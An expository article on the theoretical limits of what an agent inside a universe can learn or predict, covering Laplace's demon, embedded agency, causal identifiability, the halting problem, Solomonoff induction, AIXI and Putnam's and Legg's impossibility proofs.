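# Limits of intelligence: what an agent inside a universe can and cannot learn

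## What it means to learn everything from inside a universe

The limits of intelligence are limits on what an agent can learn or predict, however well it reasons. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever produces the observations in response to those actions. Some limits come from a shortage of memory or computing time, and better hardware relaxes them. Others may hold even for an agent with unlimited computing power, because the agent is part of the universe it is trying to learn about.

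The classic picture of an intelligence without limits comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), which grew out of a lecture of 1795, he imagined an intellect that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the situation of every being in it, and that can analyse all these data. For such an intellect "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". Laplace wrote that the human mind would always remain infinitely removed from it. *Living Together* (2017), a work on human and machine intelligence, therefore treats the intellect as a straw man, since Laplace knew that nobody could have the right model, complete data and enough computation all at once. This slightly overstates the case, because Laplace did believe that each state of the universe causes the next and denied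 only that people could ever work it all out.

Laplace assumes that his intellect is given its data, and everything else depends on that assumption. For Newtonian gravity, the data he lists are insufficient. *Strong Determinism* (2022) points out that the intellect would also need the velocities. The same work argues that deterministic laws alone are not much help in predicting the next election. They yield a prediction only when combined with the exact microscopic state of the universe at some time, which someone would have to find out.

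### An intellect made of matter

Laplace's intellect is a dualistic agent, which stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through inputs and outputs. The informal survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the idea with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, is also dualistic. Emmy, the survey's other character, is playing real life. She is an embedded agent, a physical part of the environment she is learning about, so she is smaller than it and made of the same stuff.

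If Laplace's intellect were in Emmy's position, it would have to keep its data in some piece of matter. *Facing Complexity* (2011) argues that a complete model of the universe inside the universe would have to contain itself, and so on without end. This regress doesn't rule out every complete model, because a description can be far shorter than the thing it describes, and a program can refer to its own full text. But in a finite universe, an internal model can't have a separate piece for every piece of the universe, because the model is only part of the universe and so has fewer pieces. A related theorem in *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) shows that when an automaton runs inside a larger computation, the finite size of its internal state space limits its capacity.

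The intellect also has to get its data through physical contact with the rest of the universe. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, study this in a deterministic toy world of classical particles, each with a position and a momentum. Observers are made of the same kind of particles as everything else. An observer's knowledge is a record, which is some function of its own physical state. It learns by letting an apparatus interact with an object so that the record comes to match some property of the object. Even though the observer knows the laws and the details of the interaction perfectly, what it can learn depends on how much it knew beforehand about the state of the apparatus. If it knew nothing, it learns nothing that a repeat of the measurement would confirm. If it had partial information of a certain kind, it learns at most half of the object's variables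 (all the positions and none of the momenta, say), even when the record captures the observer's own state completely. If it knew the state of the apparatus exactly, the limit disappears.

No physical process in the toy world can make the initial state of such an apparatus more definite than it already was, so an observer cannot create the information it lacks. An observer whose record uses only half of its own variables can determine the full state only of objects up to half its size, so it cannot determine the full state of the universe. Gonda and his co-authors also find that predicting an object's state is harder than reconstructing its past. An observer can learn what state an object was in by swapping states with it, but the swap erases that state from the object. Their world is linear and far simpler than the real one, so the fractions do not carry over. In general, though, we cannot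 infer from a universe's determinism what an observer inside it can predict.

### Three senses of "everything"

"Learning everything" can mean predicting as well as possible what one will observe next, identifying the law that produces the observations, or knowing what untried actions would have brought about. Laplace's intellect can do all three, but an ordinary learner may be able to do one without the others, even in a very small world.

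Suppose two lamps, A and B, are either both on or both off each second, with equal probability. In World 1, a hidden coin toss sets lamp A, and a wire makes B copy A. In World 2, the coin sets B, and A copies B. An agent that watches the lamps for a year will learn that both are on half of the time and that one is never on alone, so it will predict them as well as anyone could without access to the coin. But it won't know which way the wire runs, so it won't have identified the law. It also won't know what would happen if it forced lamp A off, because B would go off too in World 1 but would keep following the coin in World 2.

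The example is the smallest case of a construction in *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026). One of *n* lamps follows the coin, and each of the others copies some lamp. There are *n*^(*n*−1) possible wirings, or a billion for ten lamps, and all of them look the same to an observer who only watches. The agent can find the right one by forcing each lamp off in turn to see which lamps depend on it.

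Such worlds are common among the causal models that researchers usually study. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in separating seeing, doing and imagining as three levels of causal knowledge. According to the summary in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), they proved that for almost all models, the data from seeing leave questions about doing and imagining open. Background knowledge can close much of the gap. Emadi shows that observations fix the effects of actions up to a constant number of bits if the agent already knows which variables influence which, if the sources of noise are independent and if every combination of values has some chance of occurring.

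Learning what would have happened is harder than learning what an action does. Suppose a lamp comes on half of the time, whether or not anyone presses a button. A hidden coin might set the lamp while the button does nothing, or the button might reverse whatever the coin has set. Every experiment gives the same statistics in both cases. Yet if the lamp came on after a press, then without the press it would still have come on in the first case but stayed dark in the second. Emadi builds families of models with this property, in which no number of such experiments can determine what would have happened.

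Under suitable assumptions, a learning agent comes to correctly estimate the value of the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that it is following. But according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), it need not learn the value of actions it does not take. If it wrongly believes that a better policy is worse, it may never try that policy and so never discover its mistake. *Exploration Potential* (2016) adds that the agent's model of the environment need not converge to the truth either.

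### Measuring what an agent learns

Information theory puts numbers on this. The entropy of a variable *X* measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

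where H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains in *X* once one knows *Y*. The measure is symmetric, so *Y* tells as much about *X* as *X* about *Y*.

In the world of the two lamps, each lamp has an entropy of 1 bit, and the mutual information between them is also 1 bit, because seeing one lamp reveals the state of the other. Let *W* be which world the agent lives in, with even odds for each. The mutual information between *W* and any number of passive observations is exactly 0, so waiting longer or computing faster does not help. But if the agent forces A off and looks at B, B is always dark in World 1 and dark half of the time in World 2. The entropy of B is then about 0.81 bits, of which 0.5 would remain on average if the agent knew *W*, so a single trial yields about 0.31 bits about *W*. If B goes dark in all of ten trials, the odds become 1,024 to 1 in favour of World 1.

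### The halting problem and the diagonal argument

An agent that has identified the law still has to work out what follows from it, which can be hard even when the law is a program of a few lines. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) describes a program that searches for twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, and prints one digit for each new pair. Anyone can understand the program completely, but when the paper was written, mathematicians did not know whether it would keep printing digits forever.

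Someone may settle that particular question, but no general method can settle all questions of this sort. A function is computable if some program can work out its value for every input in finite time. The halting problem is to find a program that decides, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. No such program exists, and the proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose that there is one, and call it H. Given any program *p* and any input, H outputs "stops" or "runs for ever" after a finite time, and the output is always correct.
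2. Use H to write a new program, *q*. The input to *q* is the text of some program *p*. The first thing *q* does is to run H on the question whether *p* would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If H outputs "stops", *q* enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", *q* stops at once.
4. Now run *q* on its own text. If *q* stops, then H must have output "stops", in which case *q* loops for ever. If *q* runs for ever, then H must have output "runs for ever", in which case *q* stops.
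5. Either way there is a contradiction. Writing *q* was easy once H was available, so the mistake lies in step 1, and H does not exist.

This is a diagonal argument, a proof that constructs a case for which a given machine's answer must be wrong. The name comes from a table with all programs listed down the side and the same programs, as inputs, along the top. Each cell records whether the program stops on that input. The program *q* does the opposite of every entry on the diagonal, so it differs from each listed program on at least one input, even though the list was supposed to include every program. Textbooks usually credit the proof to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor this proof there, though they think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit. Stephen Kleene gave the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem"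 in 1958.

The halting theorem rules out a single program that is right about every case, but many individual cases are easy. It also applies to machines with unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory must either stop or return to an earlier state, and a larger machine can detect either outcome. Halting is also limit computable, which means that a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though one may never know when they have settled. The guessing program starts with "runs forever", simulates the program in question, and changes its guess once if the simulation stops. If the simulated program never stops, the first guess is right, but the agent can never confirm it by this method.

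The trick works on physical predictors too. If a lamp is wired to a predictor so that it lights up exactly when the predictor's output is "dark", the predictor will be wrong about the lamp. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (David Wolpert, 2017) shows that arguments of this kind do not depend on any particular laws of physics.

Programs can also be used to measure how complicated a single object is. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a very low K because a short loop can print it. A list of the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the list. Switching programming languages changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object. Entropy, by contrast, is defined for a probability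 distribution rather than a single string.

Much of K's usefulness comes from a counting argument. There are only so many short programs, so among *N* different objects at least one has a complexity of about log₂ *N* bits or more. Emadi applies this to the lamps: the pattern that an observer sees has a short description of constant length, while most wirings of *n* lamps need about (*n*−1) log₂ *n* more bits, or 30 for ten lamps. K is not computable, because confirming that a program is the shortest would require trying every shorter one, and some of these would still be running, with no general way to tell which will never stop.

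### What each kind of evidence can establish

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether an embedded agent could learn everything, and some are stronger than others. A theorem is certain, but only under its assumptions, and a small change in these can reverse the result. In the toy world of Gonda and colleagues, an observer can learn at most half of an object's variables, but it can learn all of them if it knows the exact state of its apparatus. Applying a proof about ideal learners to a real agent therefore depends largely on whether the agent meets the proof's assumptions.

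A physical bound, such as a limit on how much information a region of space can store, applies to every agent regardless of its design, provided the physics behind it is right. A conceptual argument that a superintelligence with unlimited power is incoherent, however, would not rule out superintelligence in the ordinary sense, which is a system that far exceeds humans across a very broad range of cognitive tasks.

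Measurements test real predictors, but a failed prediction looks the same whether the predictor lacked knowledge or no predictor could have succeeded. Laplace recalls that the comet of 1456 terrified Europe as a sign of divine anger. Edmond Halley later recognised that it returned regularly, and Alexis Clairaut successfully predicted its return in the spring of 1759. The comet had seemed disorderly only because people did not understand its motion, and Laplace expected the same to be true of everything else, down to the path of a molecule of air. Weather forecasts for the first few days have kept improving, but Heninger and Johnson report in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that after about ten days, simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages. The forecasting record alone cannot show whether more knowledge would remove this limit, as it did for the comet. They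 use chaos theory, the study of systems in which small errors grow exponentially, to argue that part of the uncertainty can never go away.

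## What Solomonoff induction and AIXI provably learn

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner. It uses Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian prediction over all computable hypotheses, with more initial weight on the simpler ones. The learner has unlimited computing power and assumes only that some computable process, possibly a random one, produces its observations. AIXI extends the method from predicting to acting. Both have proofs of success, but those for prediction are much stronger.

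### Learning by elimination

Suppose a learner has a list of *N* hypotheses, each of which predicts an exact sequence of 0s and 1s. The list is its hypothesis class, and the problem is realizable if the true hypothesis is on it. *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) compares several strategies. One is to follow the first hypothesis that fits the data so far and move down the list whenever a prediction fails. If the true hypothesis is in place *m*, the learner can make *m* − 1 wrong guesses. A much better strategy is to predict what the majority of the surviving hypotheses predict. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the survivors drop out, so the learner makes at most log₂ *N* wrong guesses. With a million hypotheses, the worst case falls from 999,999 wrong guesses to 19.

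When the list of hypotheses is infinite, the learner can replace the majority vote with a weighted vote. Each hypothesis starts with a positive weight, the weights add up to at most 1, and the learner predicts the outcome backed by the most remaining weight. Each wrong guess then removes at least half of the remaining weight. The true hypothesis always keeps its weight *w*, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/*w*) wrong guesses.

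### The universal mixture

Solomonoff's hypothesis class contains every computable hypothesis. A hypothesis here is a program that takes the observations so far and works out a probability for each possible next one, so it can describe a noisy process as well as an exact one. Each hypothesis ν starts with the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit hypothesis starts with about a thousandth and a 20-bit hypothesis with about a millionth. The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another, and the definition of K used here requires that. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the choice to two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and William of Ockham advised preferring the simplest. In Solomonoff's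 scheme every hypothesis has some weight, and the simple ones have more.

The universal mixture is the weighted sum of all these hypotheses:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

Here *x* is the string of observations so far, and ν(*x*) is the probability that ν gives to that string. The predicted probability of a next symbol is the value of M for *x* followed by that symbol, divided by the value of M for *x*. This amounts to Bayesian updating. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that observation, then rescales the weights. If "a fair coin" starts with four times the weight of "always 1", then after five 1s in a row the fair coin's relative weight has shrunk by a factor of 32, and "always 1" is eight times as heavy.

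Rathmanner and Hutter describe another way to get the same mixture, up to a constant factor. A universal computer runs a program made of random coin flips, and *x* is assigned the probability that the output starts with *x*. Short programs are more likely to come up by chance, so the mixture favors simplicity without anyone building in that preference.

No program can list exactly the hypotheses that always give an answer, because of the halting problem. Leonid Levin therefore enlarged the class of hypotheses to include functions that a program can only approximate from below, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. The mixture belongs to this larger class but is not computable.

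### Why the mixture keeps up with the truth

Let μ be the true hypothesis. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so dropping all the terms except the one for μ can only make the sum smaller:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)

However long the sequence gets, M gives it at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it. Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about losses:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

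The left side is the log loss of the mixture, which sums how improbable each observation was under the mixture. This total exceeds the log loss of the true hypothesis by at most K(μ) bits.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s without any randomness. The true hypothesis gives this sequence a probability of 1, so M gives any initial stretch of it a probability of at least 2^(−1,000). M's probability for the stretch is the product of the probabilities it gave to each symbol in turn. When a learner guesses the likelier symbol and is wrong, the symbol that appeared had a probability of at most one half, so the product at least halves. The product can't fall below 2^(−1,000), so a learner that always guesses the likelier symbol makes at most about 1,000 wrong guesses. A learner that tried the programs one at a time could make something like 2^1,000 wrong guesses.

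No other method can improve on this by much. For every string of 1,000 bits, a program only slightly longer than 1,000 bits can print that string followed by zeros forever. Among all these sequences, half of those that match the bits seen so far continue with 0 and half with 1 at each of the first 1,000 steps, so any predictor averages 500 mistakes on those steps. Hutter notes that for most environments a number of errors proportional to K is unavoidable. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the predictor can learn the missing bits only by observing them.

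For noisy sequences, one averages the same inequality over all the sequences that μ might generate. The expected extra log loss then splits into one term per step, the relative entropy, which measures how far the probabilities from M are from the true ones. In natural logarithms, each term is at least as large as the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. This gives Solomonoff's bound:

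Σₜ E[ Σₐ (M(a | past) − μ(a | past))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + O(1)

The inner sum runs over every possible next symbol *a*, E is the average over sequences drawn from μ, and O(1) is a constant that depends on neither μ nor the length of the sequence. The factor ln 2, about 0.69, converts bits into natural units. For binary sequences, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) counts the error for only one of the two symbols, so its bound is half as large.

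If K(μ) is 1,000, the squared errors add up to at most about 693 over an infinite future, leaving the constant aside. They must therefore shrink towards zero, and on average the mixture can be off by more than 0.1 at most 69,300 times. A related bound limits wrong guesses. If a predictor that knew the true probabilities guessed wrong a million times because of the noise, the mixture would guess wrong at most about 1.08 million times. If that predictor made 100 million mistakes, the mixture would make less than 1 per cent more.

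The inequality between log losses holds even if μ is not the true distribution. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that it holds on every sequence and relative to every computable predictor, so the mixture would do nearly as well as any computable rival even if nature were not computable. Sterkenburg is more sceptical about Ockham's razor. The proof works because every hypothesis has some positive weight, and he sees no clear contribution from simplicity beyond that. The weights do determine the size of the constant in the inequality, though, and Hutter argues that no other choice of weights would give significantly better bounds.

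### What the prediction bound does not fix

The bound limits the number of errors but not when they occur. A very short program can print a billion zeros and then switch to the digits of π, and no learner could be sure of the switch beforehand. Rathmanner and Hutter give a more encouraging example, an environment that repeatedly shows the same picture. If the picture takes a million bits to describe, the original bound allows about a million errors. After one full showing, a much tighter bound applies to future errors, because describing the rest of the environment takes little more than the instruction "repeat what you saw". This future bound is small when the past contains most of the information about what is coming. Otherwise, it is no better than the original bound.

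The mixture also never becomes completely certain. After *n* ones in a row, it gives a zero a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)). Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the mixture therefore gives a zero more probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, since 1,000,000 has a shorter description.

A learner can also predict well without finding the true law. Hutter notes that if several hypotheses keep making the same predictions, the weight may never settle on the true one. In the world of the two lamps, for instance, the mixture would always keep some weight on each direction of the wire.

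Finally, K depends on the universal machine, which is in effect the programming language. Changing the language can alter K by up to the length of an interpreter between the two languages. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, the limit for the 1,000-bit sequence rises from about 1,000 wrong guesses to about 1,500. The difference hardly matters over a long sequence, but Hutter concedes that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter can be arbitrary. Sterkenburg adds that the difference can be as large as one likes if one chooses the machine after fixing the sequence. Hutter suggests putting our existing scientific knowledge in front of the data, so that the sequence is long from the start. For an agent that acts as well as predicts, a badly chosen machine can do permanent harm.

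### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI uses the same mixture to choose actions. At each step *t* the agent takes an action *a* and receives a percept *x*, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward *r*. It aims for the highest total reward up to the end of its life at step *n*, and it chooses

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(xₜ₊₁) … max(aₙ) Σ(xₙ) [rₜ + … + rₙ] · M(x₁…xₙ | a₁…aₙ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

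- M(x₁…xₙ | a₁…aₙ) is the universal mixture over programs that take actions as input and print percepts. It is the total weight of the programs that would respond to these actions with these percepts. Everything before step *t* is the agent's actual history, so programs that contradict the history contribute nothing.
- [rₜ + … + rₙ] is the reward from now until the end along one possible future.
- Σ(xₙ) adds up the possible responses to the last action, each weighted by M, and max(aₙ) selects the last action with the best result.
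- The earlier pairs do the same for every step back to the present. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent will see each response before it has to choose again.
- arg max(aₜ) picks out the action that begins the best plan. The agent takes it, receives a percept and repeats the whole calculation.

The formula has no separate term for curiosity, so the agent experiments only when it expects this to increase its total reward. Suppose that button A always gives a reward of 0.5, while button B has a 0.3 probability of always giving 1 and a 0.7 probability of always giving 0. With one press left, the agent chooses A, since B's expected reward is only 0.3. With ten presses left, pressing A every time gives 5. Trying B once and then staying with the better button gives an expected 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 9 × 0.5 = 6.15, so the agent tries B.

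### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Hutter turned this ideal into a definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had surveyed some 70 informal definitions and wanted to capture success across a wide range of environments. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. As *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains, the total reward in each environment must have a finite limit, since otherwise the sum could be infinite. Random environments count as computable too, as long as a program can work out their probabilities.

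AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. The earlier paper *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* rewrites the sum as the agent's expected reward in the universal mixture, which is what AIXI maximises. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, adds the condition that the measure and AIXI must use the same universal machine. This condition matters because one can design a universal machine that gives one chosen environment a very short program and all the others very long programs, so that scores depend almost entirely on the chosen environment.

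AIXI therefore has the best weighted average, but other agents can do better in particular environments. Suppose a safe opens only for one 20-bit code and gives a reward each time it opens. An agent with the code built in opens the safe at once, while AIXI has to search for the code. That agent does worse than AIXI in the many environments where the code is useless. No agent can match AIXI in every environment and beat it in some, because its weighted average would then be higher than AIXI's.

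### AIXI as an upper bound today

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, use AIXI as the upper end of a scale of machine intelligence. The scale starts with human-level systems, followed by superintelligence, which they define as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. Real systems could approach AIXI but never reach it. They don't compute Legg-Hutter scores and say they don't use the measure literally, but it gives a definite meaning to the idea that intelligence has a maximum.

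AIXI is a method of learning that starts with no data, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure rather than with a finished model. A comparison with a trained model would require first giving AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised system may do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI is certain to do better only as the tests broaden towards the whole range of computable tasks.

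The upper bound applies to an average over an enormous class of worlds, most of them nothing like ours, so it doesn't determine how good a machine could become at chess or medicine. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this average may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in our world. Restricting the class of worlds is possible, but it would add strong assumptions. Some programs approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each further gain.

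### Beyond the agent's own history

No bound as strong as Solomonoff's holds for an agent that acts. Someone who watches the owner of a safe enter the same 20-bit code every day, and predicts each bit, will make at most about 20 mistakes, plus a constant. An agent that has to find the code by trying may fail 1,048,575 times, because each failed attempt rules out only one code, whereas the watcher sees the right answer after every guess. Hutter used a similar puzzle to show that the number of errors can grow like 2^K rather than K, for AIXI and for every other agent that does not have the answer built in. In the same work he concluded that sequence prediction has a universal solution if computation is ignored, but he presented AIXI's universal optimality only as a claim.

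Hutter proved that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth along the history the agent actually experiences. To choose well, it would also need accurate predictions for the actions it doesn't take, which the theorem does not cover. Suppose the agent with the two buttons gives the good version of B a probability of only 0.05. With ten presses left, trying B is now worth less than 5, so the agent presses A until the end. It correctly predicts every reward it receives and never finds out what reward B would have given.

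The proofs also assume that the environment is computable and separate from the agent. Genewein and colleagues write that the view that a computer could simulate every physical process is widely accepted but disputed by some, such as the physicist Roger Penrose. Sterkenburg considers the computability assumption hard to evaluate. Hutter represents the agent and environment as two machines that exchange symbols on shared tapes, each with a private memory that the other cannot read or alter. An embedded agent has no such private memory. AIXI could not represent its own situation exactly, because AIXI is not computable, while all its hypotheses are computable or can at least be approximated from below.

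## Proofs that no computable learner is universal

Solomonoff's mixture learns to predict every computable sequence, but no program can compute the mixture. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable method can learn to predict every computable sequence. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. According to Sterkenburg, Putnam took Carnap to be seeking a universal formal method of learning from experience, and he set two conditions that no method can meet together: it should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable.

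### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam's own proof was somewhat involved, but the argument has a short version.

1. Take any computable predictor, meaning a program that receives a finite string of 0s and 1s and works out a probability for each possible next symbol.
2. Run it on the empty string and write down the symbol to which it gives the lower probability. In a tie, write 0.
3. Run it on everything written so far, add the less likely symbol, and repeat this step forever.
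4. These instructions are themselves a program, so the resulting sequence is computable.
5. The predictor never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half, so it never learns the sequence.

Take a predictor that only counts. Its probability for a 1 is the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of symbols so far plus two. The first five rounds go like this:

| String so far | Probability of a 1 | Symbol added |
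|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 2/4 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 3/6 | 0 |

The result is 01010..., which alternates forever. The pattern is simple, but even after a million symbols the counting predictor gives the next symbol a probability of at most one half. Its log loss therefore grows by at least one bit per symbol, while a program that alternates 0 and 1 has zero loss.

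A better predictor, which keeps separate counts of what has followed a 0 and what has followed a 1, soon learns to predict the alternating sequence. But the same recipe run against this predictor produces 001 and then 0011 repeated forever, which it never learns. Any further repair yields another computable predictor, for which the recipe produces another sequence it never learns. Randomising doesn't help either. A program can estimate a randomising predictor's probabilities to any desired accuracy, and so generate a sequence that keeps the predictor's success rate close to that of pure guessing.

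The argument constructs a sequence that defeats a given predictor, not one that defeats every predictor. For any computable sequence, some predictor is right from the start, because the sequence's program can be built into it. Generating the sequence as the proof does takes at least as much computation as running the predictor, which has to be run at every step, though some of the resulting sequences, like the alternating one, also have programs that need much less computation. The proof gives no reason to think that such a sequence arises in nature for any particular learner, but an opponent with a copy of the learner's program could produce one.

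### Whether Solomonoff induction escapes

Solomonoff's mixture meets Putnam's first condition but not the second, though it may still be close enough to computable. Levin's enlarged class of hypotheses, which includes functions that a program can only approximate from below, seems to avoid the diagonal argument. That argument works by doing the opposite of whatever a program outputs, so it fails where a program never produces an output. The enlarged class can therefore contain a member that covers all the others, and Solomonoff's mixture is one such member. A program can approximate the mixture's probability for a string by running all programs in parallel and adding the weight of each one that prints the string.

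A prediction, however, is a ratio of two such probabilities. Both rise as the approximation improves, so the ratio can move either way. Sterkenburg generalises Putnam's argument to show that no program can approximate the predictions from below. Suppose some program could. A second program could then use it to write 1s until the approximate probability of another 1 passes one half. This must happen, because the mixture learns the sequence of all 1s. The approximation never overshoots, so the true probability is above one half as well. The second program then writes a 0, returns to writing 1s until the approximation passes one half again, writes another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, so the mixture should learn it. But the sequence contains infinitely many 0s at places where the mixture gave 1 a probability above one half, which is a contradiction.

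The predictions are therefore only limit computable. A program's estimates of them eventually settle, but an estimate that has passed one half may drop below it again. Accepting all limit-computable predictors as possible methods does not give us a universal one among them, because Putnam's original argument also applies to machines that can look up answers to the halting problem. Together, the two proofs show that widening the class of accepted methods in this way fails at every higher level too.

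Anyone who uses a limit-computable predictor has to decide when to stop refining the estimate and make a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can make it, the method can't be used in practice. Sterkenburg considers the defence that Solomonoff induction is the best compromise between the two conditions, and answers that one could equally say it falls short on both. He concluded in 2026 that there can be no universal prediction method. The error bounds for the mixture still hold, because they don't assume that it can be computed.

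Machine learning has a similar principle, known as "no free lunch". Every learning algorithm relies on restrictive assumptions, its inductive bias, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. The simplest argument for the principle is that, whatever a learner has seen so far, as many possible sequences continue with 0 as with 1. Putnam's argument is harder to dismiss because it shows that every computable learner also fails on a sequence with a definite pattern. Most of the sequences in the simpler argument are patternless, and one could reply that nobody expects a learner to predict them. Sterkenburg cautions that exact no-free-lunch results depend on how one defines the learning problem and success; with a weak enough definition, there can be a free lunch.

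### How complex a powerful predictor must be

No computable predictor can learn every sequence, and one that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of about *n* or more. Legg (2006) proved the second result in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* for predictors with unlimited time, memory and data. Each prediction is a single symbol, and a predictor counts as having learned a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point.

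The proof uses the diagonal sequence again. Suppose that a predictor *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. The program that generates the diagonal sequence for *p* consists of *p* itself and a few lines that reverse its output. If those lines take *c* bits, the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c. But *p* fails on this sequence, so its complexity must be greater than *n*. It follows that

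K(p) > n − c

If *c* is 100 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits must be more than 9,900 bits long.

Predictors of roughly this length do exist. One such predictor stores *h*, the number of programs of up to *n* bits that print forever. To predict the next symbol, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have printed that far, then uses the symbol from one that agrees with the data. Once the sequence is long enough, only programs that generate it are left. Storing *h* takes little more than *n* bits, or about 1,021 bits for *n* = 1,000. No general program can compute *h* from *n*, because the predictor could then be far shorter than the theorem allows.

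Many complex sequences are easy to learn. A sequence of a million coin tosses followed by zeros forever has a complexity of around a million bits, but a program that always predicts 0 makes no mistakes after the tosses end. The theorem applies only to predictors that learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity.

Legg also found single sequences on which every short predictor makes infinitely many mistakes. The proof uses a supervisor program that counts the mistakes made by every valid predictor shorter than *n* bits and always copies the one with the fewest so far. Applying the diagonal construction to the supervisor produces a sequence that it predicts wrongly at every step, so the predictor with the fewest mistakes always makes another. Because there are only finitely many predictors, all their counts grow without limit. A program only slightly longer than *n* bits can generate the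 sequence, and most of that program stores the number of valid predictors.

Such sequences take an enormous amount of computation to produce. Legg showed this by describing one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program can print the first *n* symbols in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large *n*. After seeing *n* symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, and follows the first one, in a fixed order, that reproduces the data and prints one more symbol. Predicting the 51st symbol this way could take 2^102 steps, or about 5 × 10^30, so nobody could use it. But it greatly narrows what the impossibility proofs imply for an agent with unlimited computing power. If every pattern in the agent's universe can be computed within the 2^n limit, a single short program can learn all of them.

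Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, point out that the complexity theorem also holds for complexity measures that include computing time or memory, because reversing one symbol takes almost no extra time or memory. Legg extends the theorem to agents that choose actions for their future rewards. Such an agent has to predict those rewards, so a very powerful computable agent must be complex too.

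### What mathematics cannot prove about predictors

Legg's second theorem is about finding these powerful predictors. In any given system of axioms, once the level of complexity is high enough, no one can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even though such predictors exist.

To see why, suppose that the axioms lead to no false statements of this kind, and let *n* be large, say a million. A program can go through all possible proofs one by one until it finds a proof that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, then print that predictor and stop. This program is short. It contains the axioms, the rules for checking proofs and the number *n*, which takes only about 20 bits to write down. If the search succeeded, a program of perhaps a few thousand bits would produce a predictor whose shortest program has about a million bits.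 That is impossible by the definition of complexity, so no such proof exists.

The argument follows Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some truths. The threshold depends on the axioms and the programming language. Legg and colleagues estimate that it is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices, or about 125 characters of text. Legg concluded that developing very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental.

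The theorem rules out proofs of one very strong property, success on every sequence up to a certain complexity. It does not rule out proofs of weaker guarantees, so powerful learners can still be analysed. For example, Legg also proved that a short program learns every sequence that takes little computation to generate.

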